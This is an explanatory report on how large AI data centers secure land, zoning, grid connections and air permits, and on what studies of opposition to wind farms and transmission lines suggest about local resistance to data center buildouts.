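# Local opposition and physical threats as constraints on the buildout of frontier AI compute

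## How a large AI data center gets land, permits and power

An AI data center is a group of buildings that house specialized computer chips and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies train their most capable AI models, and run them for users, at a small number of very large sites. Frontier compute is the computing capacity at those sites. Each site needs land and either a grid connection or its own power plant, and is subject to a local government. Residents, elected officials, utility regulators and courts can delay a project at particular points, and once it opens, a saboteur or a hostile state can damage it. How much opponents can achieve depends on which approvals the site needs and which one it is waiting for.

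### The largest sites

Builders measure these sites by power, because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Before the current boom, a data center needed 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), according to a Gartner analyst interviewed in Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026). Frontier sites now need several hundred MW, and the biggest have passed one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, enough to power a city the size of San Diego. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

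A data center's "capacity" can mean either its IT power, which is what the computing hardware can draw, or its facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and other overhead and is 20% to 50% higher. Companies don't always say which one they are announcing.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates each site's size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its data cover 99 AI data centers worldwide with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. The United States has the most large sites, led by Texas with 15 and by Ohio and Virginia with seven each. Epoch's current estimates and projections for the leading sites in five regions follow.

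| Site | Place | Owner of the chips | Main users | IT power now | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee, with turbines in Mississippi | SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW |
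| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 1,022 MW, 2028 |
| Hyperion | Holly Ridge, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 MW | 2,064 MW, end of 2029 |

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is the fifth-largest AI data center already running, at 636 MW. Its sister site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at 2,263 MW.

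These figures are estimates and change over time. About 80% of Epoch's IT power figures should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its November 6 ranking put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. The Abilene total covers eight buildings. As of September, Oracle had confirmed six of them, or 618 MW, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* infers the opening of the other two from the pace of earlier ones. Hyperion has the widest gap between announced and estimated capacity. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives the campus 5 GW of IT capacity, well over twice what Epoch projects for 2029. Later phases might close some of that gap.

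### Land and zoning

A developer usually begins with an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy a parcel at an agreed price within a set time. Only the landowner has to agree, and the deal can close in weeks or months. Neighbors have no formal say and may not hear of it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* that Meta "quietly" bought roughly 1,400 acres next to its 2,250-acre Hyperion site. An option costs far less than the land, so a developer can hold several at once in different counties and decide later.

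Zoning is the first public step. Many large data centers are built on farmland, where the local code often doesn't allow them without a rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then a city council or county board votes. The process may take a few months, or more than a year if the project is contested. Neighbors can testify, sue over the result and, in some states, petition for a referendum. Officials can also put off a decision. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission tabled an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

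Moratoriums mainly affect this stage because they halt new applications or permits and usually don't apply to projects that already have their approvals. Korolov cites a tracker that lists 127 US jurisdictions with moratoriums, in addition to the statewide one New York imposed in July 2026.

Some projects never face a rezoning vote. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a site outside city limits may not need one, which is probably part of why Texas has so many data centers. Developers can also reuse industrial buildings. Converge Digest's *xAI Commits $20B to 2 GW AI Data Center in Mississippi* reports that xAI bought an 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, and began refitting it.

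### The grid connection

A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility. Engineers study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the load, list the upgrades needed and estimate their cost. The developer signs an agreement to pay for the upgrades, and the utility builds the substation and any new line. This process is called interconnection.

Authority over a data center's power supply is split. In much of the country the utility works with a regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network across several states. State commissions regulate retail electricity service and decide how to divide costs among customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. Consumer advocates, other big customers and rival developers can object in commission proceedings, and landowners can fight the route of a new line.

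The interconnection study alone often takes about nine months, and longer where requests pile up, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026). FERC thinks 60 to 90 days should be enough. Building the equipment takes additional time, and in crowded areas the wait in the queue outweighs every other delay. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility at one point stopped taking requests.

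On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional operators under its jurisdiction to justify or rewrite their rules for customers of 50 MW and above. PJM, the operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, expects to host as much as 70% of future US data centers. It proposed cutting power during shortages to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed a single one-year review, which is much longer than 60 to 90 days but covers both new loads and new power plants (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

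### On-site power and air permits

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection build their own generation. Stargate, the $500 billion data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has seven US sites, and at least three of them will use on-site natural gas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At Abilene, where the developer has lined up about 1,180 MW of turbines, Cleanview suggests they may serve as main power at first and become backup once the full grid link is live. Training a model tolerates interruptions better than serving customers does, so a site used for training can start on less reliable power.

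Some newer plans go much further. Latitude Media's *The problem with the US gas bonanza for data centers* describes a project in Pike County, Ohio, with OpenAI as tenant, that would pair 8 GW of IT capacity with 9.2 GW of gas generation. It also describes a planned 7.65 GW off-grid facility in Pecos County, Texas.

Gas turbines on this scale need an air permit, normally from a state environmental agency acting under the federal Clean Air Act. The Act gives the agency a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source. Smaller sources can get a permit in months. The agency takes public comment, and opponents can appeal a permit or sue an operator for running without one.

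As opposition to more gas generation in Memphis grew among local and state leaders, xAI bought a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from Colossus 2 and across the state line. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that Mississippi regulators let the company run turbines there for a year without a permit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes faster approval as a possible motive for the purchase. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity, according to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*.

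In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. The state confirmed 46 temporary units, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. That month the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. On-site power let Colossus 2 avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it made the site dependent on permits that opponents can challenge in court. The site still kept growing and reached the top of Epoch's table.

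### Water, construction and chips

A site that cools its chips by evaporating water needs a contract with the local water utility, or a state permit to pump groundwater or draw from a river. It may need another permit to discharge wastewater. A contract can take a few months if the utility has water to spare, while a disputed withdrawal permit can take a year or more. Farmers, residents and downstream users can object.

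Many of the biggest builders have designed their sites to use less water. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates liquid and evaporates none, and New Carlisle cools with outside air. But closed-loop cooling is less efficient in a hot climate. Vantage, the developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW of IT power, and Epoch puts the facility total at about 2 GW for this reason. A developer who cuts water use to satisfy neighbors therefore needs more power, which is usually harder to get than water.

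Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to a report by the data firm Sightline Climate covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). City or county inspectors sign off on the work. Residents can complain about noise and traffic, but by this stage their best chance of stopping a project is a lawsuit over an earlier approval. Epoch AI assumes by default that it takes 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install racks, connect the network and begin operating.

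The two best-documented builds differ a lot in speed. At Abilene, crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first of eight buildings went live about 16 months later. Epoch estimates that the last two opened around the start of November 2026. At xAI's Colossus 2, clearing started in February 2025 beside an existing building, and the first cluster was running by mid-October. Part of the difference came from xAI's willingness to do work that the utility normally does. If the account in *The Factory That Changed Everything* is right, xAI built its own substation at one Memphis site in 97 days, while the city utility normally takes 12 to 18 months.

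Data center buildings are now often finished before they have power. At Meta's Prometheus site in late August 2026, twelve data-hall tents looked complete but sat idle, waiting for gas plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects that the last six tents won't run before mid-2028. At Meta's Hyperion site, three buildings were complete by September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* shows no computing there until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy expects two new gas plants to be ready.

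Chips come last, and no local body has a say over them. Buyers order from Nvidia or have their own designs made, and delivery depends on how much the chip and memory factories can produce. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) think memory and logic chips could replace power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If so, losing a site would reduce total computing capacity by less than the site's size suggests, because its chips could go into another building with spare power.

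### Five things that can happen to a project

Opposition or attack can have five different effects, and news reports tend to run them together.

- **Cancelled.** The developer gives up, and the capacity does not appear anywhere else.
- **Delayed.** The site opens where it was going to, but later.
- **Moved.** The capacity opens in another town, state or country. For the residents who objected this is a complete win. For the total amount of computing it may change nothing but the date.
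- **Made dearer.** The site opens in place and roughly on time, but with costs it would otherwise have avoided, such as its own turbines or a larger payment toward the grid.
- **Damaged.** Someone physically harms the site, or the substation that feeds it. This can happen after every approval is in hand.

Cancelled projects can be hard to distinguish from relocated ones, even with good information. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW, then dropped the expansion and moved that capacity to other locations. Microsoft took up an adjacent 900 MW site with the same builder. A local tracker might call this a cancellation, while OpenAI would call it a move, and Abilene still got most of the construction. Local opposition does not seem to have played any part.

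Delays have been much more common than cancellations. In February 2026 Sightline was tracking nine cancelled projects, while more than a quarter of the 110 projects due worldwide in 2025 had run late. Axios lists power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition among the causes, so these figures don't measure the effect of opposition alone.

Whether a delay matters depends on the project's slack, the time it has before it needs the frozen approval. If Epoch's dates for Hyperion are right, a three-month halt to work on its last buildings in late 2026 would probably not delay any of Meta's computing capacity, since the power isn't due for another two years. A three-month delay to the gas plants could delay that capacity by the full three months.

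### Requests for power that nobody will use

By August 2026, developers in Texas had asked to connect 474 GW to the grid, up from 48 GW in 2023 and more than five times the state's record peak demand. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported that data centers made up almost 90% of the queue in June. The queue then grew by 36 GW in about six weeks, which is more than the facility power of all 99 AI sites that Epoch tracks worldwide. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on a Reuters analysis, reports that requests across the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South exceed 700 GW, over ten times what US data centers now consume.

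Nobody expects most of the data centers in the queue for grid connections to be built. Filing a request has cost little, and an early place in the queue can decide who gets connected first. A developer with options on land in three counties therefore has good reason to file in all three, even if it plans to build in only one. If it waits until it has financing, it may end up behind a developer who filed on speculation two years earlier. The industry calls the resulting excess requests "ghost demand", and they can arise without anyone lying.

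The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, says its own forecasts, which implied that the state must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, are wrong because of data center requests (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the state's interconnection queue, and ERCOT delayed the first batch review under its new process (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Projects that don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

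Requiring developers to put up money for a place in line seems to shorten the line quickly. Stanciuc reports that when the utility company Exelon asked for more collateral, 40% of the demand disappeared. Some of that demand may have come from real developers short of cash, so 40% is not an exact measure of phantom demand. FERC wants the regional operators to adopt similar measures, with readiness requirements that rise as a study proceeds, disclosure of duplicate requests, and a secured minimum payment that covers the cost of upgrades if the data center never connects.

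Counts of blocked projects can overstate how much computing opponents have stopped when a developer files for the same data center in several places. If a developer files in three counties, withdraws from two after residents protest, and builds in the third, a tracker that adds up withdrawn projects at their announced size would record two defeats, each as large as the data center that got built, even though no computing was lost. The disputed national totals of blocked projects are open to this error. Epoch avoids most of it by including a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, but this rule also leaves out any real project that opponents stopped before construction started.

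## Studies of opposition to wind farms and transmission lines

Disputes over AI data centers are recent, and nobody agrees yet on how many projects they have stopped. Disputes over wind farms and high-voltage transmission lines go back much further and involve a similar problem, because neighbors bear the noise, the towers and the loss of farmland while the electricity goes to people far away. Researchers have measured how often neighbors object, how long their objections delay projects, and whether money or a fair hearing changes their minds. Most of this work concerns wind, and only some of it is a good guide to data centers.

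### Three kinds of acceptance

Researchers use the term "social acceptance" for the study of why people support, tolerate or resist energy projects. The field's best-known framework comes from *Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation* (Wüstenhagen, Wolsink and Bürer, 2007), which introduced papers from a 2006 conference in Switzerland. At the time, governments had set ambitious renewable energy targets, and wind projects kept running into disputes over the landscape.

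"Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation: An introduction to the concept" (2007) divides acceptance into three dimensions. Socio-political acceptance is support for a technology, and for the policies behind it, among the public, politicians and other influential groups. Community acceptance is how residents and local officials respond to a particular project. It depends on who bears the costs, whether residents had a real say, and whether they trust the developer. Market acceptance is the willingness of customers, investors and companies to put money into the technology.

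A project can have one kind of acceptance and lack another. *Wind Energy: The Facts* points out that people who support wind power in general don't necessarily support a local wind farm. Data centers have an extreme form of this mismatch. Their market acceptance is so strong that developers have requested hundreds of gigawatts of grid capacity, but a county board can still reject a project.

### Why places refuse a popular technology

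In Britain in the early 2000s, about 80% of the public supported wind energy, but developers had commissioned only a quarter of the wind capacity they had contracts for. Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, called this mismatch the social gap. They distinguished it from the individual gap, where one person favors wind power in general but fights a particular wind farm. Only one of their three explanations for the social gap requires anyone to be inconsistent.

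A democratic deficit arises when most people want a wind farm but a minority controls the decision. Planning often follows a "decide, announce, defend" model, in which the developer picks a site and then defends it at a hearing that mostly attracts critics. People who want to protect their view have a strong incentive to object, while people who care about climate change gain almost nothing from one more wind farm and stay at home. At Carno in central Wales, a 1994 consultation drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, a survey of a random sample of residents a few miles away found 74% in favor of an existing wind farm and 23% against.

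Bell and colleagues noted that the Carno wind farm was approved despite objections, and that the later survey may overstate support at the time of the decision because local opposition usually falls once the turbines are up. They also doubted that a local referendum would solve the problem, because the people who don't write letters may not vote either.

The second possibility is that support is qualified. Most people who tell pollsters they like wind energy have conditions in mind, about landscape, birds or noise, that the pollsters don't ask about. A resident who opposes a wind farm on a treasured hillside may be applying the same conditions she would apply anywhere else. The Campaign to Protect Rural England has openly held this position, welcoming renewables as long as they do not damage the countryside.

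The remaining explanation is self-interest, which is what people usually mean by NIMBY ("not in my back yard"). Each community wants the country to have wind power but would prefer that another community host it. One local wind farm adds a negligible amount to the national supply and may spoil a favorite walk, so each community refuses. *Public Response to RE Developments* (2018), from the Irish energy research center MaREI, describes this as a social dilemma in which refusal at every location means nothing gets built, despite a clear consensus in favor.

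Bell and colleagues thought all three explanations probably played some part, and that measuring how much each contributed would take a demanding research program. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Aitken (2010) complained that researchers had taken the high poll numbers as given, seldom asking who commissioned the polls or how pollsters chose the sample and worded the questions. Wind farms with contracts can fail because the price is too low or the grid connection too expensive, so objectors can't be responsible for all of the three quarters of contracted British capacity that went unbuilt. Counts of stopped data centers can likewise include projects that failed for reasons other than opposition.

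### The case against the NIMBY label

Politicians and developers still use the NIMBY explanation freely, but *Beyond NIMBYs and NOOMBYs*, a review that applies the wind research to hospital closures, describes it as "widely discredited in the academic literature". Critics say that the word is an insult that lets developers dismiss objections without answering them, and that few opponents fit the definition.

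Krange, Figari and Kaltenborn (2025), in *Wind Power and NIMBYism in Norway*, tested the second complaint. In an online survey in the summer of 2021, 1,220 Norwegians gave their views on wind power in Norwegian nature and in the natural areas near their homes. Support was 37% nationally and 27% locally. Only 32 people fit the NIMBY pattern of liking wind power in general but disliking it nearby. They made up under 3% of the sample and 7% of those who liked wind power in general. Most of the others who liked it in general but not nearby were neutral about it nearby. When Krange and colleagues also counted people who were neutral about wind power nationally and disliked it locally, the share rose to only 17% of those who liked it or were neutral about it nationally.

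Living near wind power didn't seem to turn people against it. Among respondents with an existing or planned wind farm in their area, 42% were positive about local wind power and 37% were negative. Among those with neither, 22% were positive and 52% were negative. However, Krange and colleagues asked about attitudes, and a few angry people can defeat a project whatever the average resident thinks. Their sample also mixes people living near finished turbines with people waiting for a permit decision.

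In *Rethinking NIMBYism* (2009), the environmental psychologist Devine-Wright proposed replacing the NIMBY explanation with one based on attachment to place. He argues that a place can become part of how people see themselves, and that they defend it when a project threatens its character. He calls this place-protective action. Devine-Wright and Batel (2017) apply the approach to power lines and nuclear plants as well as wind farms.

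Unlike simple self-interest, the theory predicts that the same project should provoke different reactions depending on how residents see the place where they live. That happened in North Wales, where a developer proposed a 750 MW offshore wind farm. Researchers held group discussions and collected questionnaires from 488 residents of two coastal towns. In one town, people saw the bay as a place of natural beauty that restored residents and visitors, and felt that the turbines would industrialize it and fence it in. There, the residents most attached to the town were the ones who turned against the project. How far they trusted the main parties also affected the outcome.

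*Place attachment and preferences for land-based wind power* reports a Norwegian experiment in which people chose between hypothetical versions of a wind farm. Those with stronger attachment to the area required more compensation and more often chose to have no wind farm at all. On this view, a self-interested objection can still be reasonable, because the resident is losing something of value, and a developer can't judge from property prices alone how much payment would be enough.

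### How often wind projects meet opposition

*Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) provides the best count of opposition to wind farms, covering 1,184 US and 231 Canadian projects between 2000 and 2016. The researchers collected almost 36,000 news articles, matched them to projects by name, and had pairs of student coders look for protests, lawsuits, attempts to block a project through legislation or permitting, and hostile letters to the editor. They found opposition to 197 US projects (17%) and 41 Canadian ones (18%).

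In the United States, the share of projects that met opposition rose from 13% before 2009 to 19% from 2009 to 2016. In Canada, it rose from 8% to 21%. Opposition was also concentrated in a few regions, affecting 31% of projects in the northeastern United States and 37% in Ontario. The US projects with and without opposition differed as follows.

| US wind projects, 2000–2016 | No opposition | Opposition |
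|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 987 | 197 |
| Average capacity | 70 MW | 110 MW |
| Average number of turbines | 39 | 60 |
| Average turbine height | 221 feet | 239 feet |
| White share of local population | 81% | 89% |
| Hispanic share of local population | 13% | 6% |
| Median household income | $49,500 | $50,300 |
| Republican vote share | 67% | 68% |
| Projects with some community ownership | 28% | 19% |

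The differences in income and party vote were too small to be meaningful. Ethnicity was the strongest predictor, with projects 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to meet opposition where the Hispanic share of the population was 10 points higher. In Canada, by contrast, opposition was more common in richer areas and in places that voted less for the Liberal Party, which had promoted wind power in Ontario. Stokes and colleagues argue that white and wealthy communities exercise "energy privilege" when they block wind power, because doing so prolongs pollution elsewhere. Other experts disagree about how much the race result means, according to Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?*. The result could reflect who has the time, money and connections to organize.

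Where newspapers reported the size of a protest, the median was 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. A small group with a lawyer and a sympathetic county board can do more than a large crowd. In the United States, 68% of the opposed projects faced a court case and 56% an attempt at legislation, while only 37% faced a physical protest.

The 17% figure covers any visible opposition, including letters to the editor, so it is far higher than the share of projects that opponents stopped. But it misses quiet disputes, because *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* counts a project as opposed only if at least three articles describe the opposition. The main federal dataset also leans toward projects that were close to completion. Stokes and colleagues checked a separate list from Columbia University's Sabin Center and found 25 opposed projects missing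 from their data. All but one had been cancelled, and the cancelled projects averaged nearly 200 MW, well above the average for opposed projects. The main dataset was therefore most likely to miss projects that opponents stopped early. Stokes and colleagues also cite a smaller study of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States, in which 36% met some form of public opposition and 8% met a protest.

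### What opposition costs a developer

Newspapers rarely report how long a dispute delayed a project. Nilson, Hoen and Rand of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, asked developers in the spring of 2023 and got usable answers from 123 people at 62 companies (*Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report*, 2024).

These developers reported that community opposition delayed wind projects by an average of about 14 months and solar projects by 11 months. A typical project already takes four to six years from the first local contact to operation. Respondents said their companies had cancelled roughly 30% or more of the siting applications they had submitted in the previous five years, most often because of local ordinances or zoning, grid interconnection and community opposition. Opposition was the leading cause of the recent cancellations that 70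 of them described in detail. Sunk costs averaged more than $7.5 million per cancelled wind project and more than $2 million per cancelled solar project.

Two thirds of those cancellations came while the permit application was under review, and only 10% came after the permit was issued. The timing fits developers' answers about opposition. Most strongly agreed that a vocal minority causes it, and few thought they could predict it before announcing a project. Larger projects tended to attract more opposition. At least three quarters of respondents said a state authority was more likely than a local one to approve a project above 100 MW.

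Developers have reasons to blame neighbors for projects that were failing anyway, and the survey by Nilson and colleagues got usable answers from only 19% of the eligible people invited. The causes of cancellation also overlap, since more than half of the cancelled projects had two or three primary causes and restrictive ordinances often result from successful opposition. Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts* notes that interconnection, not opposition, was the most common reason developers gave for delays. The survey is good evidence that opposition delays the projects it affects by about a year, but weaker evidence of how many projects would have survived without it.

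### Neighbors after construction

Most people who live near a running wind farm don't mind it. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, by Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of a random sample of 1,705 people living within 8 km of a modern US turbine. After weighting, 57% felt positive or very positive about their local project, 34% were neutral and 8% were negative.

Being able to see a turbine made no difference to neighbors' attitudes once the researchers controlled for other factors. Being able to hear one did affect attitudes, especially inside the house with the windows closed, but only 1% of neighbors could. With noise and the other factors held constant, people within 1.6 km were more positive than people farther away.

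The survey covers only wind farms that were built, so it leaves out places where opposition stopped a project. Nearly half of the respondents had moved in after construction. They were more positive than people who already lived there, presumably because people who strongly dislike turbines buy homes elsewhere. Hoen and colleagues call this sorting, and it can improve the average attitude near a wind farm without any resident changing their mind. The 57% is therefore a poor estimate of how the same communities felt when the wind farms were first proposed.

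### Votes in Ontario

A minority of neighbors can still matter at an election. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that offered wind developers long-term contracts at attractive prices and removed local governments' planning authority over turbines. Companies then built wherever they could get land and good wind. Because communities could not accept or refuse the turbines, Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, treated their placement as a natural experiment and compared similar voting precincts with and without them.

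In Ontario's 2011 election, the Liberal vote fell by 4% to 10% in precincts with an existing or proposed turbine, and the effect reached about 3 km. Stokes estimated the total loss at 6,050 votes, mostly from people who switched parties. The same voters did not punish the federal Liberal Party, so they seem to have known that the provincial government was responsible for the policy. The provincial Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed rural anger over wind power, and the government imposed a de facto moratorium on new turbines. A year before the election, a poll had found that 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their own region.

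American voters have not repeated this pattern. In one set of estimates comparing US districts over time, each additional 100 MW of turbines raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.7 percentage points, and incumbents neither gained nor lost on average. The difference may come from Ontario's decision to override local governments, which gave opponents a single target and left elections as their only way to win.

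### Transmission lines

Transmission lines are harder to site than wind farms because every landowner along the route, and often every state, can object. There is also less research on them. Cain and Nelson examined the causes of opposition in *What drives opposition to high-voltage transmission lines?* (2013). *Close and Connected* (Nelson, Swanson and Cain, 2018) found that people who lived close to a proposed line, and people with closer ties to each other, were more likely to oppose it. The effect of distance depended on how risky people thought the line was and how much they trusted the company behind it. Social ties matter for organizing because landowners along a new line often know each other already. *Political Efficacy and Familiarity as Predictors of Attitudes Towards Electric Transmission Lines* found that whether people thought they could influence political decisions, and how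 much experience they had with existing lines, also helped explain their attitudes.

*Lessons Along the Road to Transmission Deployment* (Rogers 2025) has the widest recent evidence, from interviews with 110 people along 11 planned US lines, including 44 local officials and 36 landowners. Rogers conducted the interviews for the Great Plains Institute, a nonprofit that works on the energy transition, mostly in person while living near the routes for several months. He sorted the answers into 37 reasons for opposing or supporting a line. Opponents often cited damage to farming, the environment, property values and local culture, fear of electromagnetic fields, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take land in return for compensation. The list has hardly changed since the 1980s. In 1978, Minnesota's governor sent more than 200 state troopers to protect one line from farmers, some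 of whom shot at and toppled its towers.

Interviews like these show why people object better than they show how often. Rogers chose some lines because they had visible opposition. *Comparing policy conflict on electricity transmission line sitings* warns that research on power lines concentrates on the most bitter conflicts and neglects lines that meet little opposition. The four lines below are notorious, and a typical line will have a shorter history.

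SunZia is a 550-mile line designed to carry about 3,000 MW of mostly wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers applied for federal permission in 2008. The Defense Department objected to a route near a missile range, and the Bureau of Land Management, which controls much of the land, didn't approve a route until January 2015. New Mexico's utility regulators rejected the state application in 2018. A changed route needed a second federal review, which ended in May 2023, and construction began that September, 15 years after the first application. Tribes and conservation groups sued in January 2024 over the San Pedro Valley in Arizona. A judge refused to stop construction, which continued during the appeal. The military and a state commission caused much of the delay, more than local residents did.

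The **Grain Belt Express** transmission line would run about 800 miles from the wind farms of western Kansas toward the eastern grid. Clean Line Energy started work on it around 2010. Missouri's utility commission refused it in 2015 and again in 2017, after farmers along the route had organized against it. The commission approved it in 2019, after the state supreme court overturned the second refusal. Illinois regulators approved it in 2015 and lost in court in 2018, then approved it again in 2023, under a new owner, and lost in an appeals court in 2024. In July 2025, with the line still unbuilt after about 15 years, the federal Department of Energy withdrew a conditional loan guarantee of $4.9 billion, which Missouri Senator Josh Hawley had been urging it to cancel. In this case, landowners and their allies clearly caused most of the delay. The line needed permission from every state on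 the route, so opponents could block it by winning in just one.

**New England Clean Energy Connect (NECEC)** brings Canadian hydropower to Massachusetts through Maine. Massachusetts first chose a line through New Hampshire, called Northern Pass, but switched to the Maine route in 2018 when New Hampshire regulators refused permission. Construction began in January 2021. That November, 59% of Maine voters backed a referendum to block the line, and work stopped. In April 2023, a jury found that the developer had done enough building in good faith to have a right to finish, and construction resumed that August. The line went into service in January 2026, about three years after the original target, and its cost had risen from roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Opponents in New Hampshire had pushed the project into Maine, where opponents delayed it and raised its cost.

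SuedLink is a transmission line of roughly 700 km, designed to carry 4 GW of wind power from northern Germany to the industrial south. It was due to be finished in 2022. Residents along the route protested against the pylons, and Bavaria's state government supported them. At the end of 2015, the national parliament responded with a law that gave underground cable priority over pylons for lines of this type. This addressed the main objection but forced planners to start much of the route again, and many farmers along the new route disliked the trench as well. Digging began in 2023, the target completion date moved to the end of 2028, and the estimated cost rose to around €10 billion.

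These delays run from about three years to more than a decade. Opponents had the most effect when they won over people with legal power over the line. Landowners opposing Grain Belt Express won over regulators and courts, NECEC's opponents won a statewide referendum, and SuedLink's opponents won over the national parliament. Rogers reports that organized opponents have also persuaded county governments and state legislatures to pass laws that threaten particular lines.

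### Payments, ownership and a fair hearing

Developers usually try money first, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the survey by Hoen and colleagues, neighbors who received payments had better attitudes toward their wind farm, but the effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's views on wind power and the landscape. Hoen and colleagues concluded that compensation is "not a panacea". Some earlier researchers found that paying only part of a community can make the conflict worse, and that residents may see the money as a bribe.

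Shared ownership looks more promising. Stokes and colleagues found some community ownership in 19% of opposed US projects and 28% of the others. Projects with community ownership usually share profits well beyond the landowners who lease their fields. Communities that already liked wind power may have been more willing to buy in, so ownership may not explain the whole difference, and Stokes and colleagues call their measure crude. Developers are also reluctant to try it. More than half of the wind and solar respondents to Nilson and colleagues thought community ownership was not feasible at all, and more than half thought the same of discounts on electricity bills. They were more open to larger tax payments or community funds, but many said their projects had to compete with others on price and couldn't afford much.

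People's attitudes toward their local wind farm were most strongly associated with how fair they thought the planning process had been. Attitudes improved with each step from "not at all fair" to "very fair", and people at the top of the scale were much more positive than people at the bottom. Adding perceived fairness to Hoen and colleagues' model raised the share of the variation in attitudes it explained from 19% to 37%. Cause and effect might run the other way, since people who like the result will tend to remember the process as fair. But Bell and colleagues' account of "decide, announce, defend" gives a reason to think that fairness has at least some effect on attitudes.

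Developers' practices differ greatly from what this research recommends. Of the 87 who told Nilson and colleagues when they had started community engagement on a recent successful project, 2% had started before securing any land. About three quarters thought the public should give input, and none thought it should make the decision. On wind projects, they spent an average of $1,100 per MW on engagement before construction, compared with $22,000 per MW on securing the land. Several said they would have started talking to residents sooner on a cancelled project. But two wished they had started later, and one of them blamed a three-year engagement period for giving the opposition time to form. Secrecy may be rational for a developer on a single project, even if it damages trust in the whole industry.

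### Which findings carry over to data centers

Data centers differ from wind farms in at least five ways that affect how much opposition matters. Data centers consume power instead of producing it. Their developers build faster, have much more money, and can often choose another site. People's feelings about AI also influence how they respond to data centers at public hearings.

The findings about who organizes, and how, should transfer well to data centers. A data center burdens a few neighbors and spreads its benefits over many distant users, so the incentives that Bell and colleagues described are at least as strong. Small groups with lawyers should be able to obstruct rezonings as they obstructed wind permits. Larger projects should also draw more opposition, and frontier sites are very large. The numbers don't apply to data centers, because a megawatt of computing fits in part of one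 building and so takes up much less space than a megawatt of wind turbines.

The finding on fair procedure probably applies to data centers too, which is bad news for the industry. Buying land quietly, as Meta did beside its Hyperion site, repeats the practice of securing land before talking to anyone. The speed of the projects makes this worse, because residents who learn of a project a few weeks before the vote have little time to organize and good reason to feel that the process was a formality.

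The social gap does not transfer directly to data centers. Bell and colleagues were explaining why a technology with 80% support kept failing locally. If polls show that people don't much like data centers or AI in general, there is no gap to explain, and residents who oppose a local project are being consistent. The NIMBY label would then fit even fewer opponents than it did in Norway. Wind developers can also appeal to clean electricity, a public good that many objectors value. The public benefit of a data center is harder to name, and the project leaves the local grid with less spare power.

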